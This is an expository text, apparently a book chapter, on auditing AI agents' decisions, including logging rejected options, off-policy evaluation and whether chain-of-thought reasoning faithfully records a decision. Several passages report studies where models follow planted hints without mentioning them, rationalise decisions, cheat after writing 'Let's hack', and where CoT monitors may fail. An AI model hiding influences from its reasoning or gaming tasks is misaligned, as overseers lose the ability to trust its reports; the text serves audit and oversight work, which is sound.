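Some programs make it easy to record rejected options. A chess program that uses tree search generates the legal moves, follows each one through the possible replies, and scores the positions it reaches. The candidates and their scores already exist as separate items in memory, like the failed rules in MYCIN's history tree, so a developer only has to save them. However, many search programs prune a move, meaning they stop examining it, as soon as they can prove that it is no better than the best one found so far, so they never work out its exact score. The log should mark such a move as pruned and give the upper limit that the program established for its score.

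Developers can add a similar step to an agent. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a controller that chooses what kind of action a language model should take next: ask the user, search for information, make a change that can be undone, or make one that cannot. For each permitted action $a$, the controller predicts task success $\hat s$, the cost of the interaction $\hat c$ and the risk of a serious unauthorised action $\hat r$. It then calculates

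$$\hat Q(a)=\hat s-\lambda\hat c-\eta\hat r$$

where $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set how heavily cost and risk count, and selects the action with the highest total. If the invented shop used a controller like this, its log might give 0.64 for refusing, 0.61 for a handover and 0.20 for a refund. An auditor would learn that the handover had been an option, that it had lost narrowly, and whether cost or risk had made the difference.

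These scores are predictions, and ordinary logs record only the outcome of the action taken, so the scores for rejected actions can't be checked. Liu and colleagues tested the alternatives in a simulated environment. They copied its state at 1,036 decision points, ran every permitted action from each copy and let the same agent finish the task, which gave them 3,115 outcomes. They ran each action only once, so a small difference between two outcomes could be due to chance. The shop could do something similar with simulated customers, but it can't both refuse and refund the real customer to compare the results.

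A list of scored candidates can also omit the best option. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that receives a decision and a fixed list of candidates, and produces a probability for each in one pass. The researchers used these probabilities to select a set of plausible candidates. The sets averaged 1.5 candidates and included the correct answer 97.1% of the time, where "correct" meant agreeing with the rules that generated the test cases. But the model can only choose from the list it receives. If the invented shop's list consisted of refuse, refund and hand over, the log would contain three scores and no sign that "read the customer's notes" was missing.

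### Logging the probability of each option

Some systems choose partly at random, so that they keep learning about options they would otherwise neglect. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a Microsoft service of this kind that chose which articles to show on news sites. For each decision $t$ it logged the context $x_t$, the action $a_t$, the reward $r_t$ (such as whether the reader clicked) and the probability $p_t$ with which it had chosen that action. From $N$ such entries, anyone can estimate how well a different policy $\pi$ would have done, using the inverse propensity estimator:

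$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\,\frac{r_t}{p_t}$$

The term $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the new policy would have taken the logged action and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $p_t$ gives more weight to actions that the system rarely took.

Suppose the invented shop tries a randomised program on ten late claims. It refuses each with probability 0.8 and approves it with probability 0.2, and ends up refusing eight and approving two. Staff later judge one approval correct, which counts as 1, and the other wrong, which counts as 0. A policy of always approving matches the log only on the two approvals, so its estimated success rate is

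$$\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{0.2}+\frac{0}{0.2}\right)=0.5$$

Each approval counts five times because the program approved only one claim in five.

A simple count would also have given one correct approval out of two, because every claim had the same chance of approval. It goes wrong when the chances differ. Suppose the shop adds ten claims that came with a photograph of the fault. The program approves these with probability 0.8, and all eight of the approvals turn out to be correct. Across the 20 claims, nine of the ten approvals were correct, which suggests a success rate of 0.9. The estimator gives

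$$\frac{1}{20}\left(\frac{8}{0.8}+\frac{1}{0.2}\right)=0.75$$

The simple count is too high because the program mostly approved the easy claims. The shop could not correct for this without the logged probabilities.

Ten claims are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the true success rate is 0.5, the standard error for the first ten claims is about 0.47, and the shop would need around 900 claims to reduce it to 0.05. Three correct approvals out of ten claims would have given an estimate of 1.5, although a success rate cannot exceed 1. Accuracy also depends on the probabilities used to choose actions. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a recommender with 10,000 possible actions. When the system concentrated on actions likely to do well, 1,000 logged decisions gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 decisions made uniformly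 at random.

No amount of data helps with an option that always had probability zero. If the program had refused every late claim, the log would contain no approvals and the estimate for always approving would be 0, even if half of those approvals would have been correct. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call such gaps blind spots, and prove that the resulting error is

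$$\text{bias}=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{y\in U(x)}\pi(y\mid x)\,\delta(x,y)\Big]$$

where $U(x)$ is the set of options that had no chance in context $x$, and $\delta(x,y)$ is the average reward that option $y$ would have earned. In this example the error is −0.5. They suggest excluding those options, filling in predicted rewards, or considering only policies that seldom use them, but none of these reveals what the missing approvals would have achieved.

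To find that out, the shop would have to approve some claims that it would normally refuse. Customers could fairly object to a refusal that depended on chance. The shop could reduce this problem by randomising only in the customer's favour, refunding a few doubtful claims and never refusing a clearly valid one.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) warns that systems may log the probabilities incorrectly, or may log a final action that other software substituted for the original choice. Agarwal and colleagues met the substitution problem on the news site MSN, where editors sometimes locked an article in place and typical systems would have logged only the editors' choice. If a spending limit turned the refund program's approval into a refusal, the log should contain both. Otherwise it would omit the approval, which the program chose and the customer wanted. *Provably Auditable and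 Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes architectures that keep a ledger of such refused proposals.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied this kind of estimator to a language-model agent, a health coach that chose whether to use a tool and how detailed its answer should be. The probabilities were not in the logs, so they trained a second model to estimate them. Always using a tool came out best on average but appeared to be worse for people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The study had only seven users, so it shows that the method is feasible but provides little evidence about health coaching.

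The method also becomes much less reliable when an agent makes a long series of choices, because the weights multiply. Ten choices with a probability of 0.5 each give a single run a weight of 1,024. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites this exponential growth as a reason not to use such weights for agents at all.

### What a language model exposes

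*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to preserve rejected alternatives "when the system represented them". A language model choosing a reply may not have represented any. It computes probabilities for tokens, and "refuse" and "hand over" are not tokens in the same sense as moves are candidates in a chess program. The probability of an option $o$ in context $c$ is

$$P(o\mid c)=\sum_{w\in W_o}\;\prod_{i}P(w_i\mid c,w_{<i})$$

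where $W_o$ contains every wording that amounts to that option, $w_i$ is the $i$-th token of one wording, and $w_{<i}$ is the text before it. Software can work out the product for any single reply. It cannot add up all the ways to decline a refund politely.

A common shortcut is to number or letter the options and read only the probability of the first token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) identifies two ways this can fail. The model may begin with a phrase like "I believe the answer is", or it may produce "A" as an ordinary English word, which the developer then misreads as option A.

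Access to token probabilities is also limited. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and the reasoning models it tested did not support this feature. An option outside the top 20 has no recorded probability. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) fills such gaps by dividing the leftover probability among the missing options. This is reasonable for a survey of a model's answers, but an auditor would need to know that those numbers were filled in.

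Even a complete set of probabilities can mislead, because the software that picks the token may first discard the less likely tokens. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two open models a factual record and asked a yes-or-no question about it. The sampling settings left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for one model and 31 of 480 for the other. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, sometimes even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability. The rejected option may therefore be the one to which the model gave the higher probability. A log should keep the probabilities from before and after tokens are discarded, since the estimator depends on the later set, which gives each option's actual chance of being picked.

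Low probability also isn't good evidence that a model found an option worse. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that a recent version of Google's Gemma put nearly all its probability on one first token. When the researchers forced it to start with a less likely token, its answers were correct almost as often.

Discarded drafts in the log are better evidence, because the agent generated them during the decision. Replies from a later replay do not count as rejected alternatives. Five of the 100 invented replays of the original context ended in a handover, so the agent could have offered one, but this does not show that it considered one when it refused.

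### Alternatives that the model invents

A model asked what else it considered may list sensible options that played no part in its decision.

Shkolnikov tested a simple version of this by giving two models ten numbered options and telling them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. They could not have been recalling a choice, because the text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state whether it went on to answer "3" or "7". When Shkolnikov instead wrote a secret choice into the context, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. The models could also recover a reason that was already in the context, but otherwise they gave reasons that suited whichever option they had just named.

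Choosing a number is much simpler than deciding whether to give a refund, and a model can have a general leaning without having made a choice. Still, the result suggests a rule for auditors. If the invented agent had written "offer a handover?" in its context before refusing, it could retrieve that option when asked later, although the log would be a more reliable source. Otherwise, "I also considered a handover" would be new text.

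Models are also poor at describing how close an alternative was. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to change an input so that their own decision would change. Leading models nearly always proposed a change that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they generally proposed one that was too small to work. The refund agent might truthfully state that it would have approved a ten-day-old order, but the customer would not learn from this that the limit is 30 days.

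A list written after the action may also favour the choice already made. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models tended to stick to an earlier answer when they could see it and it was presented as their own. When the researchers attributed the answer to a different model, showing it made no significant difference. The models changed their minds 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The same bias could easily make rejected options look weaker than they were, although the experiment did not involve lists of alternatives.

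### Lists written before the action

A list of rejected options can affect an action only if the system writes it before acting. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier text has such an effect, using driving models that write out their reasoning and then choose a command. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a false version and kept the camera image the same, the models' navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

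However, a model may have settled on an action before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two small reasoning models. Before a model wrote its first word of reasoning, the classifier could predict whether it would call a tool, scoring over 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Altering that activity to push the model towards the opposite decision changed up to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. For example, one model had correctly explained that it could not play the song "Baby Shark" because its only tool set the volume. After the alteration, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

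Some models decide later. A similar classifier, applied to the model studied in *Why2Speak* (2026), scored only 0.64 to 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning and 0.976 at the end. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, also found that agents' preferences sharpened around a particular point during their reasoning. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a list's position alone whether the model had already decided when it wrote the list.

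The most direct test of lists made in advance concerns the questions a decision depends on, which are not quite the same as options. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times. Beforehand, they asked each model to predict which factual questions its forecasts would disagree about. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model suggested free throws, but the forecasts differed over matters such as how often Iowa State had forced its opponents to lose the ball. The predicted questions matched the real ones less often than a random reshuffling of the two lists would have. Extracting the questions from one finished forecast worked better but still missed many of them.

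Reber and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions require many runs. This is good advice for finding out what a model's answers depend on, but their results would not show a question that every run answered the same way, even if it was decisive. In the invented refund case, all 100 runs might assume that no fault existed.

Asking for a list can also change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence explanation made most models' choices between gambles more rational, though more than half of the reasoning models were largely unaffected. Lin and colleagues' driving models did better when they chose first and explained afterwards, but the models that chose first had also been trained differently. The shop should therefore test its agent with the list included, since asking for it may change how the agent behaves.

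A log may not list entries in the order the model wrote them. In the experiments for *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), software picked each action at random according to the model's probabilities. Where other agents could see the model's reasons, the action contradicted those reasons in 27.2% of decisions. In those cases, the software either had the model write new reasons to fit the action or left the reasons blank. This was part of the experiment's design, but a company's software could do the same to make its records look consistent. Each entry therefore needs its own timestamp and a note of any replacement.

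An auditor can test whether a list of options affected a decision by replaying the decision with an item removed or its assessment changed. If the invented agent wrote "hand over: not needed" before refusing, changing that entry to "hand over: advisable" should sometimes change the outcome. If 100 replays produce the same refusals as before, the list probably didn't affect the decision.

It is better to design the agent so that its decision depends on the list. The shop could require the model to score each of several fixed options and have ordinary software carry out the highest-scoring one. The log would then show which options were compared and why the software chose the one it did, but not why the model gave a handover 0.61. Any reason the model offered for that number would still need checking. In Ren and colleagues' example of a trading record, every field has a label for the kind of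 evidence behind it, and only the agent's rationale and stated confidence rest on its own account. The shop could similarly label its scores as an internal record and anything else the agent wrote about the options as the agent's account.

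## Is a model's written reasoning a record of its decision?

Much of what an agent writes about its options appears in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer or action. Suppose the log of the refusal in the invented example includes this text just before the final message: "The order is 34 days old. The customer has not reported a fault. The 30-day limit applies, so I should refuse."

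The written reasoning looks like part of the execution trace. The model wrote it before refusing, and it was in the context when the model generated the refusal. Harder tasks can require such text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that a transformer passes information upwards through its layers to produce each token. A result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes it down and processes it again as text, so a long enough calculation has to pass through the chain of thought. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that in the best case this text could serve as "a sort of thought logging".

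However, a model doesn't have to write down what it can compute within those layers, and comparing 34 with 30 takes very little computation. The model could have refused because of a habit learned in training or the customer's angry tone, and still have written the same three sentences.

### Planted hints

Researchers can check whether a model's reasoning omits an influence by planting one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts where the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

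Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, altered the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, then checked whether Claude models changed their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. Young reports that Chen and colleagues tested two of these models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an auditor can't assume that longer reasoning is more complete. When further training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

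Young used the same kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. Their reasoning acknowledged an influential hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Part of this variation may come from the measurement, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The choice of hints also affects the rate. In a different test that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 59% of the time.

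*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that these tests may mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning that leaves out a hint can still describe other steps correctly. This is a fair defence of what the text includes, but an auditor may need the part it leaves out. If the customer's past complaints had made a refusal more likely, the three invented sentences would conceal that, whether they were called unfaithful or incomplete.

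### Computation the text leaves out

Researchers can infer hidden influences from changes in a model's answer, as in hint tests, but they can also look inside the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths through its network to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the total, the other worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

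The model described a correct method of addition, but it did not use that method to get 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

That account was requested after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can have the same fault. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic gave a model a problem that required the cosine of a large number, along with a hint that the final answer was 4. The model's working included a cosine of 0.8, which leads to 4, but the researchers found that the model had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the intermediate step it wrote down.

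This kind of inspection is still impractical for most audits. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits involved in a prompt of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

An auditor can sometimes tell just by reading a model's written reasoning that it leaves something out. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. Anyone following the written steps would get the wrong answer, so the model must have obtained the correct figure some other way.

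### Swapping the reasoning

There is also good evidence that written reasoning can determine what an agent does. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the job of archiving unlocked log files without touching locked ones. They made pairs of histories that were identical except that a certain file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. Each model wrote reasoning for both versions. The researchers then inserted the reasoning for the unlocked version into the locked history and recorded the next command:

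| History | Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B moved the file (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B moved the file (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Written for unlocked | 45 | 41 |
| Locked | Written for locked | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Written for unlocked | 43 | 41 |

With the swapped reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file 43 times out of 114, compared with 45 times when the file really was unlocked. The swapped reasoning therefore had almost its full effect, even though the history in the context showed that the file was locked.

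The content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length. On another set of decisions, Qwen3-8B's own reasoning cut the share of attempted moves or deletions that targeted locked files from 49% to 6%. Replacing the reasoning with the same number of dots brought no such improvement.

In a harder version, the file's lock status changed once after the start, so the model had to work out whether the file was currently locked. Swapped reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B, which moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. It made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the reasoning came from outside the run, so the experiment shows that text *can* steer an action, but not that it usually does. Esakkiraja and colleagues' classifier often predicted a tool call before the model had written any reasoning,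 so the text may come too late to affect the decision.

### When a model has to write things down

Whether reasoning reveals an influence may depend on how hard that influence is to use. Emmons and colleagues proposed this in 2025 after testing Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models from six families. A simple hint gave a wrong answer in a label attached to a science question. A complex hint gave a rule, such as an arithmetic expression, that the model had to work out to find the wrong answer. They measured concealed use of the hint as

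$$\Delta=P(\text{follows the hint without mentioning it})-P(\text{gives the same answer with no hint})$$

For simple hints, $\Delta$ was above zero for every model and reached 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but its reasoning nearly always mentioned them.

Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that a model may ignore a complex hint either because it can't decode the hint without writing out the steps or because writing them out makes it less likely to follow the hint. They also found that one model may need written reasoning for a task that another can do without it. Most of the models needed it to multiply large numbers, but it raised Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points.

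These results don't help much with the invented refusal, because that decision is very easy. The reasoning would be better evidence if the agent had to work out a partial refund from several delivery dates and a discount, because it would probably have to write down the intermediate sums. Even then, the text might omit the reason the agent chose a partial refund over a full one.

### Monitoring and explaining

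Korbak and colleagues value chains of thought mainly for monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning of running models and flags signs of misbehaviour. They argue this can work because models need to write out their reasoning on some hard tasks and tend to do so on many others even when they don't need to. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. A monitor can be useful even if it catches only some of these cases, so the written reasoning doesn't have to be complete.

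They also call this opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers could let the reasoning drift away from readable English, and training that rewards presentable reasoning could make it less faithful. Models with new designs might reason without writing anything. Dhoot and colleagues saw training change the written reasoning of OLMo-3, whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model often worked out the correct answer, noted that it conflicted with the planted one, and wrote that it was giving in. After the next stage, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the planted answer and present it as its own.

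Training might also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that helps a reader predict their behaviour. This improved monitoring in several settings, but the paper doesn't establish how well the gains would survive further training.

Barez and colleagues agree that chains of thought are useful for monitoring, but deny that they amount to explanations unless someone has checked them by other means. They set out four criteria, which the invented reasoning could fail as follows:

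| Criterion | Requirement | Possible failure in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step would affect the result | The agent would refuse even if the text mentioned a reported fault |
| Causal dependence | The conclusion comes from the reasoning | The model was going to refuse whatever it wrote |
| Completeness | The text includes every important cause | Past complaints influenced the refusal, but the text omits them |
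| Soundness | The steps are valid | The model assumed that no report existed because it had not seen one |

The last criterion suits an auditor less well than the others. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can reason badly and describe that reasoning faithfully, and someone investigating a mistake would want exactly that description.

They also reply to the objection that people rationalise their decisions too. They argue that a person's account can be cross-examined against documents, whereas people often use chains of thought without any such check. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% relied on the reasoning being faithful for their methods or safety arguments. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

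The two positions are compatible because they concern different uses of written reasoning. A monitor that catches most misbehaviour across a million runs is useful even if it misses some. The customer with the 34-day order needs to know about a single run, and the written reasoning for that run may have left out the cause.

### Measurements on recent models

The newest measurements suggest that reasoning is becoming less informative in some leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests in which a second model had to work out what Astra had done, for example whether a planted change had influenced its answer. The second model saw either Astra's reasoning, its actions and final outputs, or both. It still did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. But at most lengths of reasoning, Astra's was less revealing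 than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that omits or weakens the evidence, including more cases where Astra wrote almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but not on every test. In one set of health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. However, Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the change more often than its predecessor's did, so an auditor would need to read both the reasoning and the answer.

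*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what the leading developers publish about monitorability. Google DeepMind described the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", although its reasoning was still legible. Anthropic continued to find unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though its more powerful models showed some improvement. The developers measure different things, so their results can't be used to rank the models.

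According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. They recommend using several tests because each detects a different fault. Planting hints can expose reasoning that merely justifies an answer the model had already reached. Altering the reasoning tests whether the answer depends on it. Paraphrasing the reasoning can reveal whether its exact wording carries hidden information. If it does, the model should do worse when the reasoning is reworded without changing its meaning.

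### Full text, summary or nothing

All of this depends on the auditor being able to read the reasoning, which may not be possible if the shop rents its model. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the reasoning text its interface returns is always a summary of the raw chain of thought, and many models return no text by default. The customer receives the reasoning itself in an encrypted block, according to Anthropic's support pages, and sends it back with the next request so that the model has the full context. As of January 2026, AWS's *Extended thinking* told customers who wanted the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact their account team.

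A summary of a model's reasoning may not match the reasoning, which itself may not match the model's computation. The final answer is also a poor substitute for the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. Only the reasoning mentioned the hint in 55.4% of these cases, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

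Encryption also limits replay. Anthropic's interface now checks that each encrypted block is returned with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and otherwise gives an error. Developers can choose to have the blocks removed instead. If the invented shop added the fault note and reran the final call, the model would therefore also lose any reasoning from earlier steps. The shop should remove the blocks from its unaltered replays too, so that the two sets differ only in the note.

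Providers have reasons to withhold the full text of a model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman say competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Korbak and colleagues say showing reasoning to users could create pressure to train it to look safe, which might make it less faithful, so they make no recommendation on whether to show it.

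Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw text. Developers have already given it to the evaluation organisation METR for a pilot assessment of risks from their internal models, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant access where this is proportionate to a specific purpose. But these arrangements are for people who assess models in general, and would not automatically help someone investigating one shop's refusal.

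### The standing of written reasoning in an audit

The full text of a model's reasoning, if an auditor can get it, is a record of what the model wrote before it acted. The auditor would have to test separately whether it also gives the reason for the action.

The written reasoning is most useful when an auditor can compare it with the log. The invented reasoning includes the claim that the customer has not reported a fault, but the log contains no lookup that could have established this. That mismatch is worth investigating even if something else also contributed to the refusal.

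Omissions from the written reasoning deserve much less weight than statements in it, because models often used hints without mentioning them. For example, if an agent's reasoning included "this customer complains a lot", that would be a good reason to investigate whether it broke the rule against holding past complaints against a customer, but the absence of such a remark would not show that the agent had followed the rule.

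With an open-weight model, an auditor can test the reasoning as they would a list of options, by replaying the final step with different text in its place. Changing one sentence may not be enough. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about whether a file was locked, the agent's decision to move it changed in just one pair, probably because the plan that followed was unchanged. Likewise, if the auditor inserted "the customer has reported a fault" but left "so I should refuse", the agent might well refuse anyway. The auditor should also replace the conclusion, or let the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning from the altered sentence. Barez and colleagues warn that edited reasoning can be so unlike anything the model would write that the model behaves unpredictably, so several different edits would be safer than one.

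An explanation requested after the event is weaker evidence, because it cannot have influenced the action. Even if the customer asks immediately, the model may have to reconstruct a reason, because its earlier reasoning may no longer be in the context. Mouseli and Moayedi point out that the standard software format for the Qwen models removes the reasoning from previous turns. If the earlier reasoning were still there, the model might just repeat that the customer had not reported a fault, and this repetition would not corroborate the original statement.

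## Can the trace be a by-product of the architecture?

MYCIN's developers got most of their trace without extra work, because the program had to set goals and try rules anyway. A language model's written reasoning may leave out what led to the answer, even though it can seem just as convenient to use as a trace.

A system produces a trace as a by-product wherever one part has to send another an explicit message that software can save, and nowhere else. In the invented refund case, the agent had to send a request to the database and receive a reply to learn the order's age, so recording the exchange takes almost no extra work. The network's arithmetic involves no such messages, so saving all of its numbers would not give an auditor a readable reason for the refusal.

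### When the log is the state

Most programs store the current state of things and keep a separate log. If a programmer forgets to log some kind of change, the program still works and nobody notices the gap. Software built with event sourcing records each change in a log and derives the current state from it. *Event Sourcing* (2005), an article on the software designer Martin Fowler's website, explains the idea with a program that tracks ships. An ordinary version overwrites a ship's location each time it moves. The event-sourced version records each move as an event, such as a departure from San Francisco, and changes a ship's location only by processing an event. It keeps every event in order, so someone could delete all the current locations and rebuild them from the log, or stop partway to find where each ship was on a certain day.

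*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) applies this to agents in a system called ActiveGraph. Its log is append-only, so software can add entries but not change or remove them. The system records goals, rules, tool results and everything the agent produces as events, and calculates the agent's working state from them. Each event can also link to the earlier event that triggered it. One demonstration, which researches three sample companies for an investor, made 103 model calls and 48 tool calls and logged 671 events. A reader can trace a claim about one company's revenue back to the source document and the model call that produced it, but this chain does not show which sentence of a long prompt the model relied on.

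The guarantee also depends on developers following rules, such as fetching data only through the system's own tools. ActiveGraph does not enforce these rules in advance. Code that reads a file directly will run normally, and the breach is detected only if a later replay gives a different result.

Other systems use the same pattern to establish what was in the model's context. In *L3M* (2026), the log alone determines the text that the model receives. That would help with long sessions like those in Codex, where the software shortens the history. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit that records each shortening as an event, along with the earlier events that it dropped. Saving an event took less than a millisecond. *ESAA* (2026) keeps a log of intentions, decisions and effects for software projects, and in two case studies the log was enough to rebuild the project's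 state. The larger study had four agents working at once but only 86 events.

Event sourcing makes it easy to replay a run from saved answers. A program that looked up an exchange rate on 5 December needs the same rate when someone replays the event on 20 December, so, as *Event Sourcing* explains, the software has to store the answers it got from outside. ActiveGraph treats the model as another outside source. It saves each model reply and reuses it in a replay without calling the model again. A successful replay of this kind shows that the log is sufficient to reconstruct the run, but not that the model would make the same choice again.

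An auditor can test the model's choice with ActiveGraph's forks. A fork copies a run up to a chosen event and continues from there with something changed. If the auditor changes step 150 of a 200-step run, the software makes new model calls only from that step onwards. The invented shop could fork its agent's run just before the refusal, add the fault note, and repeat the last step as often as it liked.

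Nakajima does not claim that agents built this way perform better. *Event Sourcing* warns that the more advanced features of such a system are very hard to add to software that was not designed for them, so a team that already has an agent may find it easier to put a gateway in front of the agent's tools.

### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway is a program that every tool call must pass through before taking effect. It checks the call against a policy and decides whether to let it proceed. Since it already has the call and the decision, it can save both. Nian and colleagues therefore describe evidence as a by-product of enforcement.

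One example is Aegis, which works with 14 agent frameworks. It allows a tool call, blocks it or holds it for a human, and records the tool's name, the arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so no customer would notice the delay. False alarms are probably a bigger problem. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and each of those would have delayed or stopped legitimate work.

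Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measures a stricter gateway, which saves its record before it answers and gives no decision if it can't. Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision under light load. One customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so other machines would give different figures, but this rate would be ample for a shop's refunds.

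The record lists decisions but not what happened next. In tests with deliberately introduced faults, 4,548 decisions (3.6% of the total) arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting for them. An entry that allows a refund therefore does not prove that the customer received one.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) places checks at seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. Besides allowing or denying, the checks can take other steps, such as narrowing the agent's permissions. Tallam states that the architecture governs delegated action, "not model behavior".

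In the invented refund case, a gateway would have recorded the two lookups. It would have recorded the refusal only if the shop had made "send a reply" a tool. The agent never asked for the customer's notes, so a gateway would have had no tool call to check.

### Recording refused proposals

A system can catch an omission like this if it checks what the agent wants to achieve as well as each call it makes. Agentic Redux, which *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* proposed in June 2026, works like this:

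1. Each of several sub-agents sees only part of the system's state. It may consult a language model before it proposes a change.
2. A meta-agent, which sees the whole state, works out what the state would be after the change.
3. It checks the result against a list of invariants, which are rules that must always hold.
4. If every rule holds, it makes the change and logs the new state. If a rule fails, it turns the proposal down or passes it to a human, and logs the rule concerned.

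In the paper's simplest example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either amount fits the budget, but together they exceed it, so the agents could overspend if they acted independently. The meta-agent accepts whichever proposal it handles first and refuses the other. The log then contains a rejected alternative and the reason for rejecting it, without anyone having to ask a model what else it considered.

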